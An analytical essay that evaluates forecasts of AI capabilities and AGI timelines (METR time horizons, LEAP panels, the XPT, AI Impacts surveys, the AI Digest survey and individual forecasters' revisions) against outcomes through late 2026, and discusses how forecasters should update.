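Scores on several prominent tests are now close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning. The next model can't improve much on either score, however capable it is, so scores that flatten near the top of a scale don't show that progress has slowed.

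Time horizons have no upper limit, but equal steps on that scale don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbed steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who took the first jump as a sign of rapid progress would have read too much into it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader argument that no existing measure of AI has steps of equal size, so any claim that progress is speeding up would depend partly on the chosen scale.

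This objection is weaker when the forecast is about the measure itself. Someone predicting next year's time horizon needs to know how that number tends to grow, regardless of how well it reflects general capability.

### The LEAP time-horizon question

In LEAP's survey of April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to predict the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

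The experts' median implies growth by a factor of 2.27 (3.4/1.5), or 1.18 doublings, in the remaining 8.4 months. That is one doubling about every seven months, which matches the slow trend.

| Assumption | Doublings by December 31 | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.20 | 3.4 hours |
| Midway between the trends | 1.65 | 4.7 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 2.09 | 6.4 hours |

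It is hard to tell whether 3.4 hours was too low given the evidence available in April 2026, because the answer depends on which earlier model we measure growth from. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's figures at 80% success as 25 minutes for the new GPT-5 and 20 minutes for the previous best models, one of which was OpenAI's o3. Measured from GPT-5, the record grew by 1.85 doublings in eight and a half months. With a standard error of 0.5, this favours the fast trend by about 2 to 1. Measured from o3, which METR had added in April 2025, the record grew by 2.17 doublings in a year, which favours the slow trend by about 3 to 1. METR also changed its task set and method, which adds further doubt.

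On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. This brought the record's rise to 1.05 of the 1.18 doublings that the median expert expected by the end of the year. Anthropic had already built Mythos when the survey opened, and records rise in steps as METR measures new models, so the result doesn't show that capabilities doubled in 18 days.

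With the new figure, the record had grown by 3.2 doublings since o3, in just under 13 months. For a forecaster who gave the trends even odds before seeing any of this data, the new figure raises the probability of the fast trend from 25% to 98% if the standard error is 0.5, and from 42% to 76% if it is 0.9. The second pair is probably closer to a sensible response, since a single unusually good model can put the record ahead of the trend for a while.

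A forecast for the end of the year should also have risen. If growth had continued from Mythos at the slow rate, the record would reach 6.7 hours by December 31. If Mythos had only brought forward progress that was coming anyway, the original 3.4 hours could still be right. A forecaster who gave these two possibilities equal weight would predict about 4.8 hours. A panellist who stayed at 3.4 would have had to expect almost no further progress for nearly eight months.

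But we can't tell from the published medians whether anyone stayed at 3.4. The panellists answered in a single round, so there is no revision to measure, and some may have answered after May 8.

The outcome is also not fully clear. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's original series ended with Mythos, so 3 hours 6 minutes is the latest 80% figure on the scale that LEAP used. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and that its original tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours at 50% success. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update that uses longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly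 every 3.6 months.

The working week is probably the time horizon at 50% success, METR's usual headline measure. GPT-5's time horizon at 50% was about five and a half times as long as at 80%. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, a 40-hour week at 50% would be about 7 hours at 80%. Naam's conversion from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Neither figure is a direct measurement, but both are above even the 6.4 hours that the fast trend implied in April.

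The experts' median was therefore very probably too low as a forecast of what AI could do by the end of 2026. But if the question resolves on METR's original series, the official answer could still be 3.1 hours, and the forecast would look slightly too high.

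## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

We can now compare many forecasts of AI capabilities, including those for LEAP's time-horizon question, with what happened. They date back to 2016 and come from superforecasters, AI researchers, members of the public and people who follow AI closely. Most underestimated progress, though some were close and a few overestimated it.

### The first benchmark contests

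In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted scores on two new benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams, and MATH contains problems from contests for the best American high-school students. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

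The superforecasters had some reason to expect little progress on MATH. The best score in January 2021 was about 7%, and the benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger. Steinhardt forecast even lower scores than the superforecasters did, and had the impression that most other researchers expected still slower progress.

In mid-2022 Steinhardt forecast both scores again, for July 2023, and did much better. The MATH result was slightly below the median forecast, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result was somewhat above it, at the 66th. These are only two results, but Steinhardt did not repeat the large underestimates of the year before.

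### The 2022 tournament

The XPT asked about the same two benchmarks, about QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages), and about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better than the participants expected on all four. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual results.

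| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Any one of these four results could be bad luck. They are not independent, because a model that reasons better will do better on all of them. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. However closely the results are linked, that chance can't be higher than 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely one. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 8.6%. The superforecasters' view of AI in 2022 was therefore very probably too pessimistic, but the evidence that the experts' view was too pessimistic is weaker.

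### Forecasts for 2025

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked readers for forecasts for the following year, and 421 people answered. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were far from typical. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025.

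| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

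Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. That second mistake was about what companies would report, so it is weak evidence about whether the respondents underrated the models.

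The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers also rose, though the median respondent gave that a 30% chance. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help.

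The respondents' worst miss was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to the correct figure would have produced a forecast of about $21.8 billion, closing two fifths of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 and the forecast implied 3.4.

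### What LEAP's panel expected

LEAP's panellists are more representative of the experts governments consult, and they did worse. The table compares the median expert's 2025 forecasts with what had happened by December 2026.

| Question | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath record in 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) record in 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, around the end of 2025 |
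| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) record in 2030 | 33% | At least 33%, around the end of 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median member of the public expected AI to score only 50% on FrontierMath by 2030. Among the experts, 23% had a median forecast of at least 90%, but even they allowed about four years more than AI took to reach that score.

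Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP asked forecasters about LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. Models had matched the median forecast for 2030 within weeks. Todd puts the record at the end of 2025 at 53%.

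This miss is a little less impressive than it looks. A reader commented under the institute's post that the 33% came from GPT-5.2 solving five of only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. Still, even the bottom of that range is above the 14% that the median expert had forecast for a year later.

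LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts, made in August and September 2025, of whether AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. These problems are seven famous questions in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. The forecasts came from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The three groups largely agreed, but the experts disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

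Experts with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It turned out to be the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Experts with low forecasts often replied that good scores on contest problems don't predict success on questions that need new concepts, and that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. A year later, Todd reports, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though formal validation could take several years.

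Some panellists gave low forecasts because Clay's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award of the prize, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. A stricter Metaculus question (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, which includes time for journal review but is still nine years after the apparent solution.

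### Researchers' dates for milestones

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked AI researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do particular tasks. The forecasts in the first survey did well. In 2023, Alexander graded the answers of 352 researchers on 32 milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that they had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% ranges, because AI had still not beaten the best human players of Angry Birds.

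The forecasts in the second survey, from the summer of 2022, were poor. Nine milestones arrived sooner than the researchers expected, and none arrived late. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. Five became possible with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

Some of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey began. An AI beat champion poker players in 2019, yet researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted this for 2027. Many of them probably didn't know how far AI had come outside their own specialty, and such inattention would explain their errors better than reluctance to believe the evidence. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, but that wouldn't explain why they did no better on the milestones that ChatGPT was about to reach.

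Alexander suggests that respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years for a moderately hard task, no matter what year they are asked. If they always did this, their forecast dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median date moved three years later. Respondents who learned nothing new would have left their dates unchanged, and those who saw faster progress than they expected would have moved them earlier.

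Forecast dates moved earlier after ChatGPT, but not by much. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the 2022 answers with those of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year. For most of the tasks they could compare with 2016, the dates were still later than in 2016.

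Researchers' forecasts for mathematics hardly improved. In the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat, they expected AI to need 27 years, or until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In the next survey, in December 2024, more than a thousand researchers gave a median of about 2054, as Todd reports. The date had moved back four years in 14 months, much as Alexander's explanation predicts. The exact change is uncertain because the two figures may come from different ways of combining answers, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the surveys as very similar. Both dates now look more than two decades too late. The survey asks when a leading laboratory *could* do the task within a year if it chose to, which comes before anyone does it, so the miss is slightly worse than it appears.

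The good result for the 2016 forecasts needs a correction for the same reason. When Alexander graded them, a milestone with a median date far in the future could not yet count as a miss. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals in 2066. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, which made the forecast about 40 years too late.

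### Todd's explanation of a slow forecast

Todd, a writer on AI, joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, and the October 2026 review scores Todd's own forecasts alongside everyone else's. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

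Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still tended to be too low. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025. Todd also expected a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. Todd did better on time horizons. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together by that date, and the two companies passed that figure in July.

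Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, so Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the two. As in the time-horizon example, that is the right forecast for someone who thinks the two trends are equally likely, so it was not necessarily a mistake. Todd also admits to underestimating the chance that progress would speed up further, which is a fault in the starting beliefs.

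Todd's other mistake was to treat a rise in a low benchmark score from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Anyone who does this will underestimate early progress on each new benchmark, however promptly they read the results. Todd reports having corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and having forecast more accurately since.

Even on the right scale, a forecast of FrontierMath scores depended heavily on the trend's starting point. The record was 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and 40.7% a year later. Converted to odds, which suit a score that can't pass 100%, the record grew by a factor of 2.2, and another year of the same growth would give 60% at the end of 2026. But the record was 2% just before o3. Measured from there, the odds grew by a factor of about 34, and another year of that growth would give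 96%. Models reached 94% by September 2026. A careful forecaster could have defended either number in January 2026, so a forecast of 60% would have been far too low, but it would not have shown that the forecaster updated too slowly.

### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%.

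The scenario's clearest overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. The AI Digest's respondents also expected too much on this benchmark. Revenue, however, exceeded the scenario's predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, and by September 2026 the leading company was earning about $65 billion a year, against a predicted $38 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and the result depends on how they average. When they weighted every prediction equally instead of every category, the median pace was 84%. The scenario also describes the path its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so we can't treat its errors as errors in that forecast.

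Forecasters don't underestimate technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT's participants expected too much of green technology. Superforecasters predicted that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. According to Todd, forecasters also tended to be right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026.

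*The knowability of the future* found that prediction markets were well calibrated across four platforms and twelve subject areas. This is a reason to take collective forecasts seriously, but an average over so many contracts could hide a persistent error in one small area, such as AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on the analysis's scoring scale over all questions, but by only 0.88 on those about AI. The AI questions may have been harder.

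In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), individual participants were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend, although the group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's.

### Low starting points and repeated misses

Nearly all of these forecasts lack an earlier one from the same person for comparison. The 2021 contest, the XPT's benchmark questions and LEAP's FrontierMath question show that many people started too low, but by themselves they can't show that anyone revised too little.

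The best evidence that forecasters repeated a mistake they could have corrected comes from superforecasters. In 2021 they badly underestimated how well models would score on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The actual scores for June 2022 were available for most of the XPT, yet superforecasters in that tournament gave less than a 10% chance to the scores that models later reached on the same two benchmarks. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the XPT results and found that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress. Two months later it asked LEAP's panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, and the typical forecast was again far too low.

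The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 also repeated a mistake. After two years of surprises since ChatGPT, they still predicted that AI was three decades away from a major mathematical result.

But the members of these groups changed over time. Only 45 of the about 740 researchers in the 2022 survey had also answered in 2016, and nobody has shown how many superforecasters took part in all three exercises. Forecasts that were too low in 2025 may therefore have come from newcomers rather than from people who failed to learn from 2021. The two individuals whose forecasts we can follow, Steinhardt and Todd, both improved within about a year, though people who publish reviews of their own mistakes are probably better than most at learning from them.

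Some traders still underestimated progress in 2026. Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027* lists trades from May at prices that implied a 20% to 23% chance, four months before a model scored 94%. The traders knew that the record had been about 40% at the end of 2025. Their price was reasonable on the slower of the two extrapolations above, and the trades listed were for $10 or less, so this is weak evidence that the traders forecast badly rather than had bad luck.

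### How the choice of questions tilts the record

Questions about distant dates distort the record most. In 2026 we can score a benchmark forecast for 2030 only if models have already passed it, so every forecast we score will be an underestimate, even if the panel's medians are sound. LEAP's 2030 forecasts of 75% on FrontierMath and 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro were scored early in this way. Most of its other forecasts for 2030, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI, are still open. The forecast of 14% for 2026 is better evidence because its deadline has almost arrived.

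Benchmarks also leave more room for underestimates than for overestimates. Their creators choose problems that current models can't solve, so the record score starts near zero, and it can't fall. A forecaster who predicted 13% on MATH when the record was 7% could have been too high by at most 6 points but too low by as many as 87. Forecasts will therefore tend to be too low on average, in percentage points, even if the medians are sound.

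Counting how often outcomes landed above or below the median forecast avoids this problem. In the 2021 contest, the XPT and the AI Digest's survey, the outcome was above the forecasters' median on nine of ten benchmark questions. Two of the nine were only slightly above it, and benchmarks tend to rise together, so this is weaker evidence than nine independent results. Still, question design alone doesn't easily explain the pattern.

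A different choice of questions gives the opposite impression, that forecasts overestimate AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September, four of the five settled ones had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one that came true was a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, which the XPT's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so a list of them will contain many overestimates.

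The AI Digest's survey is the fairest of these tests because its organisers fixed all the questions in advance, with the same deadline a year away. Respondents' forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. They were too high on one question, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

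## How AI timelines have been revised

Timeline forecasts, which give probabilities for when AI will reach a stated milestone, have a longer history of revisions than most benchmark forecasts. AI researchers have answered much the same question since 2016, and a few forecasters have repeatedly estimated when AGI will arrive since 2018. But their revisions are hard to interpret because a forecast date can change without any news about AI.

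### Why dates slip when nothing happens

If AGI has about a 6.7% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the median remaining wait is always ten years. A forecaster who gives a median date of January 2036 in January 2026 should change it to January 2037 a year later if AGI hasn't arrived, then to January 2038, and so on. There is a 50% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the first ten years, in which case a critic would see ten postponements in a row even though the forecaster updated correctly each time.

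Rare, large moves to earlier dates balance these small ones. The mean wait in this example is 14.4 years, longer than the median because AGI might take many decades. There is a 93.3% chance that AGI doesn't arrive within a year, in which case the mean date moves one year later. If AGI does arrive, the mean date moves 13.9 years earlier on average. These changes cancel out, since 0.933 × 1 and 0.067 × 13.9 are both about 0.93.

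The median forecast for AGI moves one year later in a year without AGI and about 9.5 years sooner if AGI arrives, so on average it moves about 0.3 years later each year. Because forecasters mostly publish medians, even a large group of efficient forecasters could push their published dates later on average.

A breakthrough can have the same effect as arrival. Suppose the mean wait is 20 years, and each year there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that cuts the mean remaining wait to ten years. A year without a breakthrough moves the mean date one year later, and a breakthrough moves it nine years sooner (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9). The chance of six years without a breakthrough is 53%, so an efficient forecaster would often postpone the date at least six times and then bring it forward by nine years, which looks much like ignoring the evidence and then overreacting.

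A forecaster may have learned something even if their predicted date stays the same. Someone who predicted 2030 in 2022 and still predicts it in 2025 has cut their expected wait from eight years to five.

Asking for the probability of arrival by a fixed date avoids the problem. In the first example, the probability of AGI by January 2036 starts at 50%, falls to 46% after one year without AGI and to 29% after five, and jumps to 100% if AGI arrives. These revisions average zero when weighted by their probabilities.

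In the records below, several revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster underreacted to new evidence, and a reversal suggests overreaction. Over a short period, however, a forecaster who updates soundly on mixed news can produce either pattern by chance.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted the 352 researchers from the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. About three of those 14 years could be explained by researchers giving the same number of years from a later starting date. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, so the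 panel doesn't show that researchers changed their minds.

The same team later surveyed researchers who had presented at two leading conferences in 2018. Their date for human-level AI was 2060, compared with 2058 for the full 2016 sample. But the new group was asked about an easier milestone, which required machines to beat only the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the two-year difference could understate how much later researchers now expected human-level AI. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, however, moved from 2059 to 2034. Researchers had apparently noticed the progress in language models without concluding that general human-level AI was much closer.

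In its later surveys, AI Impacts kept the 2016 definition of HLMI and also asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the dates that Grace and colleagues report for a 50% chance of each milestone.

| Survey | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labor | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
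| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The 2016 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2061 here and 2058 in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues because the two teams combined individual answers differently.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found the change statistically significant among respondents who were asked to name years for given probabilities. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the four new venues gave similar answers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the surveys, so the timing suggests that respondents were reacting to capability evidence.

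Forecasts for the two milestones suggest opposite conclusions about how researchers update. The HLMI date moved one year earlier and then another 13, which looks like slow updating followed by catching up. The date for full automation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which looks like overreaction. Yet the milestones are almost the same event, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are about 70 years apart, but suspect that the wording matters. Wording did affect the HLMI forecasts in 2023, when respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

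Different people answered each time, and a researcher who has never thought carefully about 2060 can easily be wrong by decades. I would therefore give little weight to the direction of any single revision except the one in 2023, when even the question wording that produced the later forecast gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast.

If researchers had overreacted to ChatGPT, their forecasts should have shifted to later dates in subsequent surveys. By December 2024, their forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem had shifted about four years later, and slippage explains only about one of those years. But this is one task out of dozens, and the shift took the forecast further from what happened.

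### LEAP's repeated question

In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question about a fixed year, 2040, so the target date did not move between surveys. Panellists divide 100% among levels of technological importance. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

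| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five. The large moves are therefore weak evidence about whether the panel as a whole became more impressed by AI.

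The level that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Their average also rose, closing about half of its gap with the experts' average. We would expect this if superforecasters had started too low and were learning, but an unusually low set of first answers would tend to rise even without learning.

The nine months between the two rounds brought strong evidence of progress, including programming scores that LEAP's median expert had not expected until 2030. The average rise of 0.20 levels looks small in comparison, so underreaction is plausible. However, panellists may already have expected much of the progress, and better programming scores are only weak evidence of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Testing for underreaction would require a third round, to see whether the next revision continues or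 reverses this one.

Two other answers from the same survey are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but did not expect it to reach 8 hours until 2030. That is 1.23 doublings in about three and a half years, or one every 34 months, whereas the forecast for 2026 implied one every seven months. The superforecasters' answers were 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028, which imply a doubling about every 15 months. The median answers to the two questions may come from different people, and some panellists may have doubted that METR would have long enough tasks. Still, the experts as a group seem to have expected a sharp slowdown to begin within months.

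LEAP also asked about AGI for the first time, so there is no revision to examine. It asked whether and when most LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100. If they do, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

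The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century and so leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. With that chance included, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. If AGI does arrive this century, experts put the chance that it comes before 2065 at 75%, so the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. A later survey that asked for an unconditional date could therefore get 2057 even if no expert had changed their mind.

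### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

People who forecast AGI publicly have changed direction more often. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts 15 forecasts with at least one published revision, including those of 13 individuals and the Metaculus community. From 2023 to early 2025, most forecasts moved to earlier dates. During 2025, several moved later, including those of Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Todd's moved earlier that year, and Todd later judged even those forecasts too slow. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated chose an earlier date.

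Over a longer period, the wait for AGI implied by Metaculus questions fell from about 50 years to about five as of 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. They also find that dates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and they regard this agreement as strengthening the evidence. But the people behind all three methods follow the same news, so their agreement strengthens the evidence less than it would if they worked independently.

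The reversals in 2025 and 2026 could be overreactions, first to a disappointing year and then to an exciting one. But a forecaster can rationally move their forecast to a later date during a year of fast progress if they had thought progress might be even faster. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting time horizons of 8 hours at 50% success by then. Progress had instead been somewhat faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump.

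Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a jump in 2025 that would bring AGI in 2027, and a 70% chance to steady progress that would bring it in 2032. The mean forecast is mid-2030. It should move three and a half years earlier if the jump comes, and a year and a half later if it doesn't, even if the steady progress is fast by historical standards.

The chart isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four dates and stretched some definitions of AGI to fit. The count of those who updated also leaves out people who looked at the evidence and saw no reason to change. Most importantly, the forecasters reacted to the same events and to each other, so 15 of them over three periods provide little more than three independent observations.

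A FutureSearch author says that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict their next update, but also reports having a feeling about its direction. Under that principle, known as the martingale rule, the feeling is a reason to revise the forecast immediately.

### Two long records

The fullest individual forecast histories come from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April figures subtract the shift of about 1.5 years that the group later reported.

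| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's forecast date moved 29 years earlier in five steps between 2021 and April 2025. Lifland attributes the late initial date to a rule of thumb that people interested in AI safety are biased toward early dates. In 2022, Lifland reported badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and by the end of 2024 another set of scores was higher than expected. This is consistent with low initial expectations of progress, slow updating, or both.

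Kokotajlo started much closer to the dates that forecasters now consider likely, having already moved his median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 later that year. His median then stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so the expected wait shrank by about as much time as had passed, as it would if events roughly matched his forecast.

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both pushed back their forecast dates for AGI. Kokotajlo credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and suspected that slower gains from larger training runs had also influenced him. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved back by about three and a half years. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, a year without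 it would move the date back by only one year, so most of the change was a response to arguments and evidence.

Kokotajlo and Lifland usually revised their forecasts in the same direction as the time before, which may indicate underreaction. If we leave out unchanged forecasts and include the three updates of 2026, Kokotajlo did so eight times out of ten and Lifland seven times out of nine. If each direction were equally likely, counts at least that high would occur about 5% and 9% of the time, respectively. But the two work together, so their results are not independent, and slippage can produce runs of small postponements even when a forecaster makes no error. The early figures are also rough; the 2018 date, for example, is a guess based on Kokotajlo's 30% probability for 2040.

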